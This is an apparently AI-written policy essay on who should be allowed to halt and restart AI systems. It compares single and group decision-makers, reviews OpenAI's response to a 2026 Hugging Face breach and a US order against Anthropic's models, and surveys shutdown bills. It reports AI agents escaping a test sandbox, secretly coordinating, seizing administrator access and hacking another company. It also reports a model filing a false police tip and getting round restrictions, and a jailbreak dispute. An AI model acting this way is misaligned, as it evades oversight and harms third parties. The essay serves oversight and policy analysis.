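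British railways offer some evidence that false stops can cause little disruption. One train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. The delays may be short partly because, on modern trains, an alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes, and the driver chooses a safe place to stop. Passengers do not always know this. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. If an AI company treats some alarms as requests instead of commands, it should tell whoever raised the alarm that someone has received it.

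### Whether the limits will hold

The history of emergency powers is a strong objection to the fourth premise. Rome's six-month limit on dictatorships failed once dictators had armies loyal to them, and American presidents have renewed one emergency for 47 years. In a smaller example, a court blocked the drilling moratorium because the government had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The Interior Department replaced the order with another to the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed this because the ruling had covered only the first order.

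Authority to stop an AI system is less tempting to abuse than most emergency powers. A Roman dictator could command armies and a president can freeze bank accounts, but an engineer who pauses a model gains nothing beyond the pause itself. The danger grows if the same person can also decide who gets access during the pause, or can threaten a shutdown to win a commercial or political argument. A government's power to take a company's model offline, for example, would be very valuable to that company's competitors.

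Defenders of a single decision-maker also point out that one person's decision is easier to review. The record shows who made it, whereas members of a group can each say that the others persuaded them. But reviewers may find it too easy to blame that one person. Perez discusses the "liability sponge", a human who takes the blame for an automated system without real control over it. A night engineer who missed a danger because the company had bought poor monitoring tools would be convenient to blame. The review should therefore cover the people who chose the tools and the staffing as well as the engineer.

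Perez would require each public order to state its reasons and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is needed. The order should also specify the conditions for restarting, and affected companies should get a prompt review. These rules would help whether one official or a committee holds the authority. A committee adds some protection because anyone trying to misuse the authority, or an AI system trying to manipulate its holder, has to win over more than one person. But that protection depends on the members being independent, so a committee of subordinates whom a chief executive can dismiss adds little.

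### Groups that are already on duty

The majority does worse than the single judge in the third case only because its members take 12 hours to decide. If three judges are already on shift and vote within half an hour, the majority's loss falls from 3.740 to 1.164, well below the single judge's 3.000. It would still be lower than the single judge's if the vote took up to about 8.7 hours. With the half-hour vote, the majority also does better than the single judge in the other two cases, because it is more likely to stop a real danger and less likely to stop a safe system. The any-one rule still has the lowest loss in the first case, where false stops do little harm.

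The quantitative argument for one decision-maker is mostly about the time it takes to assemble a group. Sah and Stiglitz expected committees to cause the least delay, because their members can evaluate a project at the same time instead of passing it up a chain.

They added that talking can change this. If each of ten members needs ten minutes to explain what they know, addressing the whole group takes 100 minutes, while speaking in pairs, one conversation at a time, takes 15 hours. The officials in the European exercises spent time arguing about what they were facing even though they had already gathered. A group on duty will be quick only if it has agreed beforehand what it is voting on and when discussion ends.

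Few companies will keep three qualified judges on duty all night, but some could afford two. The two could stop the system if both want to, leave it running if neither does, and call a third person only if they disagree. This is as accurate as a majority of three, and with the error rates in the example, the third person would join for about 19 percent of alarms. If reaching a decision then takes 12 hours, the loss in the third case is 1.900, still much lower than for a single judge. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that such intermediate arrangements can achieve combinations of errors that the pure forms can't, but they require consulting more people. The formula leaves out the second person's salary, which a small developer may reasonably find too high.

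### Stopping and restarting

The need for speed is a much stronger reason to let one person stop a system than to let one person restart it. Once a pause has worked, the danger is no longer growing, so L in the formula falls to zero and further delay only means going longer without the system. Offshore drilling rules already reserve the restart decision for one named person. An AI company could go further and require several people to agree before a restart.

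Pausing first is not always worth it. In the example, if at least one of the three judges wants to stop, the chance that the danger is real rises from 5 percent to about 16 percent. Pausing while the others deliberate then makes sense only if an hour of real danger does more than about five times as much damage as an hour of downtime. That seems likely for an agent that might be breaking into other companies' computers, but may not be true for a model that gives doctors slightly odd answers.

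The number of people who must agree to a restart also determines which error remains. Without new evidence, if two of the three judges must agree to restart, the final decision is exactly as accurate as a majority vote. If all three must agree, any one of them can keep a safe system off, so the false-stop rate stays at 27.1 percent. The arrangement works much better if people use the pause to find out what went wrong, because they then vote with better evidence than the person who stopped the system had.

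Aviation shows what that evidence might look like. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second crash and before anyone had established the cause. The American order set no date for the plane's return. Each aircraft could fly again only after the regulator had specified the repairs, in November 2020, and the aircraft had received them. When regulators grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 over battery fires, airlines had to modify the battery system before flying it again. In both cases, the restart depended on whether the repair had removed the risk, which is easier to determine than whether the aircraft was "safe".

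An AI model may not have a part that engineers can replace and test in the same way. The people who authorise a restart could still require evidence, for example that the company has found every credential an agent created, or that the model no longer repeats the behaviour in tests it has not seen. They could also return the system to a few users first. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that says who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

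A group with the power to restart an AI system can also fail to meet, or its members might never agree because they would be blamed for a bad restart, while customers are harmed by a needless delay. Emergency powers are usually given an expiry date, but if a stop order simply expired, a dangerous system would restart without anyone deciding that it should. British railways in 1898 treated a missing signal as a sign of danger. A driver who set off a warning charge on the track had to stop, then proceed cautiously, even if no further signal appeared. An AI company could combine this rule with a deadline. If the deadline passed without a decision, the system would stay off, but the decision would move to a different group, which would have to restart the system or explain in writing why it should stay off.

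## Two AI emergencies of 2026

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI restarted a series of cybersecurity tests, two days after finding that AI agents in earlier tests had taken control of part of the company's research systems. Within a week, agents in the restarted tests had broken into Hugging Face. In June, the US Commerce Department had in effect forced two of Anthropic's models offline within hours, on evidence it did not publish. At least in hindsight, OpenAI should not have restarted its tests when it did, while the Commerce Department's intervention may have been unnecessary.

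### The Hugging Face breach

During the July tests, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Most of this activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no customer relied on it. Stopping the tests would have delayed some research but interrupted nobody's service.

The timeline below comes mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and its shorter companion, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

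| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet when it should not | Shuts nothing down |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, responders find that agents have administrator-level control of an internal software service | Takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
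| 7 July | The service is back, with the known weaknesses blocked | Resumes the cybersecurity tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems | Does not notice |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announces a breach by an unknown attacker | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises another alert | Investigates and starts stopping the tests |
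| 20 July | Staff connect their agents to the breach | Tells Hugging Face, blocks the test from running and begins containment |
| 23 July | | Reports all known work with that family of models shut down, and locks away the weights |
| 25 July | | Halts all training and use of the model |
| 29 July | Staff find one more version from the same family still running | Shuts it down |

OpenAI therefore learned of the breach from the victim's announcement, and at first thought it might be a victim too. Fortune (2026) called the discovery that OpenAI was the culprit "a stunning turn of events".

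### Authority, information and judgment

Lack of authority does not seem to have been the main problem. On 5 July responders took a shared service offline and revoked credentials, which almost certainly required some authority. OpenAI's account also does not mention anyone who asked to stop the tests and was refused, although the company has little reason to disclose such a case.

But it may not have been clear whose decision it was. On 27 June the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, but OpenAI does not say whom they advised. The staff may have thought they were giving an opinion while the researchers running the test took it as a ruling, much like the confusion at the Superdome after Hurricane Katrina. OpenAI later listed "decision rights" among the things it needed to clarify.

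Poor information sharing is a better explanation. One team had seen the agents' messages in late May, almost six weeks before the compromise of 5 July. On 27 June, eight days before it, on-call responders worked out that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages. Both groups had important evidence, yet the leaders handling the compromise did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, according to OpenAI.

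Without it, the leaders saw a server that agents had broken into. They blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the agents' messages. But they did not address the larger problem, that agents with separate tasks had learned to cooperate. By 8 July, the day after the restart, the agents were exchanging messages again.

The judgment of the on-call staff is harder to assess because, as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, OpenAI published essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The test was supposed to involve hacking, so the staff may have taken an alert about hacking as a sign that it was working. If so, they made the same kind of error as the crew of the Deepwater Horizon did with their pressure test.

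Stopping the run on 27 June would have protected Hugging Face only if OpenAI had also held off further tests until it understood what the agents were doing. The attack came from tests that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards, according to the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models.

That makes the restart on 7 July the worst of these decisions. By then OpenAI knew that its agents had seized administrator-level control of one of its systems. It closed the routes the agents had used, but did not fix whatever had led them to look for those routes. Aviation regulators, by contrast, kept the Boeing 737 MAX grounded until they had specified repairs for the cause of the crashes. OpenAI's account doesn't name the person who approved the restart or describe the evidence that person had.

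In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) blame the company's management. They argue that investigators who begin with the models' behaviour instead of the company's decisions risk helping the company defend itself. They see no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable, and describe 64 days of ordinary operational failures, from the sighting in May to the shutdown of the last version on 29 July.

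The timeline mostly supports them, since OpenAI chose to loosen the safeguards, let the June run continue and restart the tests. But they overstate what staff could have known in June. Under 27 June they list about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, which makes the advice given that day look reckless, but METR counted those messages between 8 and 13 July. The models' behaviour also matters to anyone designing an alarm, since the people handling the July compromise missed its significance partly because they did not understand the agents' messages.

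Stopping the model was slow even after everyone agreed to do it. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters between the alert of 19 July and the time staff began stopping the tests. Staff blocked the test itself in about a day, but they did not halt all training and use of the model until 25 July, and on 29 July they found a version they had missed. A decision-maker with complete authority would have had the same trouble without a list of where the model was running. OpenAI is now developing tools to find and halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or evaluation.

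### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI announced its new default rule on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated detectors monitor a model as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning.

If the activity looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. The people paged may end the experiment immediately, and OpenAI expects them to pause it if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Since the alert may take 30 minutes to go out, a run could continue for about an hour after the system first detects a problem, plus any delay in detecting it.

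OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For Astra, a more capable, then unreleased model, the requirement covers any use with tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This is a large recurring expense that a developer under financial pressure might be tempted to reduce by monitoring less.

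On 27 June the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. Under the new rule, an engineer who is unsure about a severe alert no longer has to argue for a pause. The rule suits internal tests because pausing one affects no customers, and under the error model, a pause that does little harm is justified on fairly weak evidence.

The rule might still not have stopped the run of 27 June. It applies only to the most severe alerts, and OpenAI might have graded that one lower. Agents also really were probing the network, as the alarm indicated, but responders had an explanation that satisfied them. Read literally, the rule requires a pause in such a case, because the alarm was not false. A tired engineer at 3 a.m. could easily treat an explained alarm as a false one, so OpenAI should say whether explained alarms require a pause.

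The rule also depends on someone responding when paged. OpenAI says it is building a system that would end evaluations if staff do not respond "within a short period of time", but does not specify how long.

The 30-minute limit also does not determine when a paused run may restart, which was the question on 7 July. OpenAI intends to address this in its broader incident response plan, which will set severity levels, each with its own response, and specify which teams must take part. The plan will also clarify who may pause or end activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. As of August, the company had only promised this plan and had not announced whether one person or several would hold these powers.

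OpenAI was more cautious about restarting after the breach. After its two-week pause in training, it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. According to a later OpenAI account, it held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer. The breach was only one reason, and the other was early evidence that Astra might cross the company's threshold for critical cyber capabilities.

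A 30-minute limit only helps if someone raises an alarm. In July one of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police filtered it as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The company disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which also described other actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a much broader stop than the tip alone would have justified.

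### Who reviewed OpenAI's decisions

The main outside review covered the agents' behaviour, not the decisions of the people in charge of them. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They read messages and transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its plans for preventing another breach, or the earlier incidents in training.

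METR took no payment but accepted free access to OpenAI's models, using about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the review, and METR stated that, except where noted, the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also disclosed that its staff knew a harsh review might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stand by the findings.

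METR's account of what the agents did is therefore credible, but METR did not examine the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more alarming than the breach. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

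Nguyen and colleagues report that by November a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries. These bodies can demand internal messages that a guest at OpenAI's offices might never see.

In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had helped investigate the hack, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of breaking its policies on sensitive information, while they said it was putting its interests before safety. Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. Either way, OpenAI now relies on staff to pause expensive work whenever they are unsure, and the firings may make some of them worry about what will happen to them if they do.

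### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The letter required the company to get a government licence before giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable has more safeguards and was open to the public, while only selected organisations could use Mythos.

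The restriction took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick had not formally ordered a shutdown, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions and threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The restrictions would last "until further notice".

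Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal authority. The authority became public four days later, when Bloomberg published the letter. Lutnick had used an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. The department had often used such notices to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

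Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework plausible on its face. Under American export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Anthropic's users only send the model questions over the internet and get answers back. They do not receive the model itself, so it is far from clear that this is an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

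According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the rule Lutnick cited was an odd choice because it concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it found no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

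Both sides agree that the dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated one. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and restricted the model only after the company refused. He also said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable.

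Anthropic described something much milder in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

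Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, and had conceded at Fable's launch that probably no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The government also had reasons to exaggerate the danger. It had been fighting the company since early in the year, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. No one has publicly and independently tested either side's account of the jailbreak.

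Anthropic and its critics in government were closer on principle than this suggests. Two days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block a dangerous frontier model based on an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. The company repeated in its statement that it wanted the government to have this power, but under a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts.

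Anthropic lost its two best models for more than two weeks, and paying customers had to go elsewhere, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the loss. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to the public model.

Justin Hendrix explained in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* that many allied governments were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but it may have made some of those governments' systems easier to attack. A French presidential candidate, Bruno Retailleau, warned that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". A week before the order, the White House had itself directed that no company should be able to disable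 an AI system the American military depends on.

After two weeks, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. DW reported that he wrote in another unpublished letter, which Reuters saw, that Anthropic had agreed to measures including proactively detecting and addressing security risks. The company also promised to let federal officials test new frontier models before release.

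Lutnick never published a standard that Anthropic had to meet. Fortune (2026) reported that when the partial release began, it was unclear what the company had done to satisfy officials. The models came back with extra security limits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government may have found a real weakness, or Anthropic may have accepted the limits only to reach a settlement.

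The order had no expiry date. The department that imposed it also decided when to end it, and no other agency had to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

On 18 June members of Congress sent the department a letter asking about its authority, process and evidence (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada asked a court to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. Neither effort offered a decision within days, when it would have been most useful. Rozenshtein concluded that Congress should write proper standards if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off. Representative Lieu introduced his shutdown bill the following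 month.

### Comparing the two errors

OpenAI's case was a missed stop, but the Anthropic case is harder to classify. If Sacks was right, the order halted a model that could have armed hostile states. Anthropic's account was that anyone could get the same help from a rival's model, which would mean the order provided almost no protection even if the jailbreak worked as described. Anthropic's account seems more likely, because the government left rival models alone and allowed Fable back within three weeks, but the government has not published the evidence that would settle the question.

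Neither case supports the usual argument for a single decision-maker, that a group would take too long. OpenAI had ten days between the first alert and the restart, enough time for even a slow committee to meet several times. At the Commerce Department, one official acted quickly without consulting other agencies, and that haste was a large part of the problem. A few days' notice might have let Anthropic keep the models available to organisations it could vet, as it did two weeks later.

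The Hugging Face breach supports naming one person, but for a different reason. Different people made the observations of late May, 27 June and 5 July, and nobody put them together. An incident lead who stayed responsible from the first warning until the restart would have had a better chance of seeing the pattern. Staying in the role throughout would matter more than acting quickly, and the lead wouldn't necessarily need the final say.

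The harm also fell mainly on people who had no part in either decision. If OpenAI had stopped its tests, it would have borne the delay, but Hugging Face bore much of the damage when OpenAI did not stop them. That gives a developer a reason to keep going. Commerce Department officials had the opposite incentive, since they might have been blamed for a cyberattack but did not have to pay for Anthropic's lost business. OpenAI's staff should therefore give written reasons whenever they let a run continue or restart after a severe alert, and the department should do so whenever it wants to extend an order beyond the first few days.

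## Laws and bills that say who may order an AI system shut down

The Commerce Department had to use an export rule when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. Congress has not passed a law written for stopping a dangerous AI system, but several bills would give a named official the power to stop one. California is seeking a similar power, and the European Commission already has one that takes longer to use. China relies mostly on its general emergency and internet laws.

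### Who decides under the AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop their models, and would let the government order them to use it.

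The text before the U.S. House of Representatives gives the decision to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but does not need the agreement of either.

The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that operate such systems, offer them to third parties and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year.

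Before issuing an order, the secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event qualify if they happen outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
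- a loss-of-control scenario, which the bill defines very broadly.

The secretary may then order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, from suspending one account to shutting the system down. The company must preserve the model's weights and technical records, tell users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Homeland Security must check that it has, through an audit, an inspection or another review. If the weights are preserved, investigators can study the model, and the company can restore it if the order was a mistake.

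The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as refusal. The company also has 60 days from the date of the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

Because silence counts as refusal, the company learns the outcome of its petition within a week. But the rule also lets the secretary reject a petition without giving a reason, and a company whose lawyers need three days to understand the order loses its chance to have it reconsidered.

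A company that defies an emergency order faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $20 million is almost 15 times its daily revenue from the technology. Homeland Security can impose a penalty only after notice and a hearing, so in an emergency it would probably have to rely on the attorney general, who can ask a court to enforce the order.

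### What the bill leaves out

An order under the bill has no expiry date. The bill does not specify who may restore service or what evidence they need. The secretary must report to Congress on the incident, the determination and the actions ordered, but has no deadline. The bill provides no compensation for a mistaken shutdown.

Congress has already set a time limit on one comparable power. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary issue orders to protect the electric grid, without notice or a hearing, once the president has identified a grid security emergency. Each order expires after 15 days unless the president determines in writing that the emergency continues. This is a fairly weak check because the president can keep renewing the order, but it does require someone to review the order every two weeks. A shutdown law could copy the deadline and keep the system off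 by default while a court considers an extension.

The secretary, who could issue the orders, could also widen the group of companies that must obey them, because the bill requires the department to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year. Federal agencies normally have to invite public comment on such rules, and the definition of a covered incident would stay fixed in the law.

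### Would it have applied in 2026?

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face breach and the June order against Anthropic. The bill's current wording makes both claims doubtful.

OpenAI's agents were taking part in cybersecurity tests when they broke into Hugging Face. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article, argues that the bill's exemption for structured testing therefore excludes the incidents that prompted it. That may be an overstatement, because the bill defines red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, so OpenAI's lawyers could plausibly have argued that no covered incident had occurred.

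They could also have argued that the bill did not cover the unreleased prototype responsible for most of the activity. The bill applies to companies that make "such technology" available to third parties. That phrase could mean frontier AI in general, in which case OpenAI qualifies through the models it sells, or only the particular system that caused the incident, in which case the prototype falls outside the bill.

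Even if the bill had clearly applied, Homeland Security might have learned of the incident too late for the secretary to stop it. A company would have 15 days after becoming aware of a covered incident to report it. OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken over one of its internal services, so its report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

The exemption will keep causing problems. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), published by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu says the bill is urgent because of unauthorised hacks of other companies. The same article notes that models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies during cybersecurity testing. Congress could solve much of the problem by exempting only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

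The bill applies no better to the Anthropic case. A jailbreak mainly creates a risk of misuse, because the model does what a user wants. Officials could argue that a jailbroken model is acting against its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context", which the bill counts as loss of control. But they would have to show that this had already happened outside a test, and the evidence in June was a demonstration. The bill also doesn't change the export rules, so the Commerce Department could send the same letter again.

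### The rival federal proposals

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three more recent bills would put the power in the Commerce Department. Each would create a regulator there to have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. A later discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release, so it would come much closer than Lieu's bill to covering OpenAI's prototype.

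Under the SAFE draft, the commerce secretary's power to order emergency halts would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues object that 18 months is a very long wait. The delay also means the secretary could stop models long before evaluators were in place to supply good evidence.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations for evaluations and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require an official's approval before a developer could release an advanced model, whereas Lieu's bill would let a model run until an official objects. But approval before release does little about an agent that escapes during development.

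Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which Politico obtained, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

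Anthropic's trigger is better than Lieu's in one respect, because officials could act on a risk before anything had happened. But the risk would have to be enormous, and the Hugging Face breach would probably have fallen short. If Anthropic's own account of the June jailbreak is right, the draft would have prevented the order against Anthropic. The company has an obvious interest in a high threshold, although that doesn't make the threshold wrong. Evaluators would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to report an imminent risk, which is slow for an emergency. The companies they evaluate could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

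A Senate draft from September would also let Washington block unsafe models, but it would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's draft would override some state AI laws. None of the three Commerce Department bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable political shift. Any of these federal bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

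### California's recommendations

California considered a shutdown requirement two years before Lieu's bill. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* of 2024 (SB 1047) would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. It would have covered unreleased models, which Lieu's bill may not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, then revived the idea in September 2026 after a series of incidents with rogue agents, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026).

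The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, companies would need verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and the state would be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testing would cover training and development as well as release. The state would also be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

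The recommendations give the power to "the state" without specifying an official, a time limit or a way to appeal. Legislators would have to settle all three in a bill. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

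A proposed ballot initiative would give the power to a commission. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission could issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm and, in limited circumstances, make a company delay expanding its AI's capabilities. A commission might be harder to pressure than one official, but it would need a rule for meeting at short notice.

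California has the advantage of being close to many of the companies. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies there. Their servers are often elsewhere, though, and a company could argue in court that one state may not shut down a service for the whole country. Another advantage is that the state may hear of some incidents sooner than Homeland Security would under Lieu's bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the state's current law, SB 53, requires a report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident presents an imminent threat.

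### Europe and China

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission "request" that a provider reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

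The AI Act takes its procedure from EU product law. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to comment. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. This is better than Lieu's bill, which leaves it to the company to ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and lets the secretary leave the request unanswered.

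The AI Act sets no expiry date for a restriction, and a lawsuit suspends one only if the EU's courts agree. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it probably would not have covered OpenAI's prototype either. A model withdrawn from Europe could also still run on servers elsewhere, such as in Virginia.

China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, includes AI safety among the risks that officials must prepare for. China sorts incidents into four levels of severity, and higher levels of government lead the response to worse ones. The power to stop a service comes from other rules. Regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service if the company refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. In a major security emergency, the State Council, China's cabinet, can approve temporary limits on network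 communications in a particular area.

Chinese law requires governments to end emergency measures once the danger is under control, but the government itself decides when that is. Companies can in principle appeal to a higher authority or sue. This arrangement may allow fast action, since one government controls the regulators, the networks and most of the electricity supply, but it offers few outside checks on a mistaken shutdown.

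A dash in the table below marks a point left open by the governor's list, the sponsors' announcement, or the accounts by Hashim and colleagues and Bot Mutiny.

| Law or proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland security secretary, after consulting two others | A covered incident has occurred | No expiry date | Reconsideration within five days of a petition; federal appeals court |
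| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Commerce secretary | Serious and immediate danger | — | Sponsors promise due process |
| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | Federal government, with a new Commerce Department regulator | A dangerous model | — | — |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal government | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | — | — |
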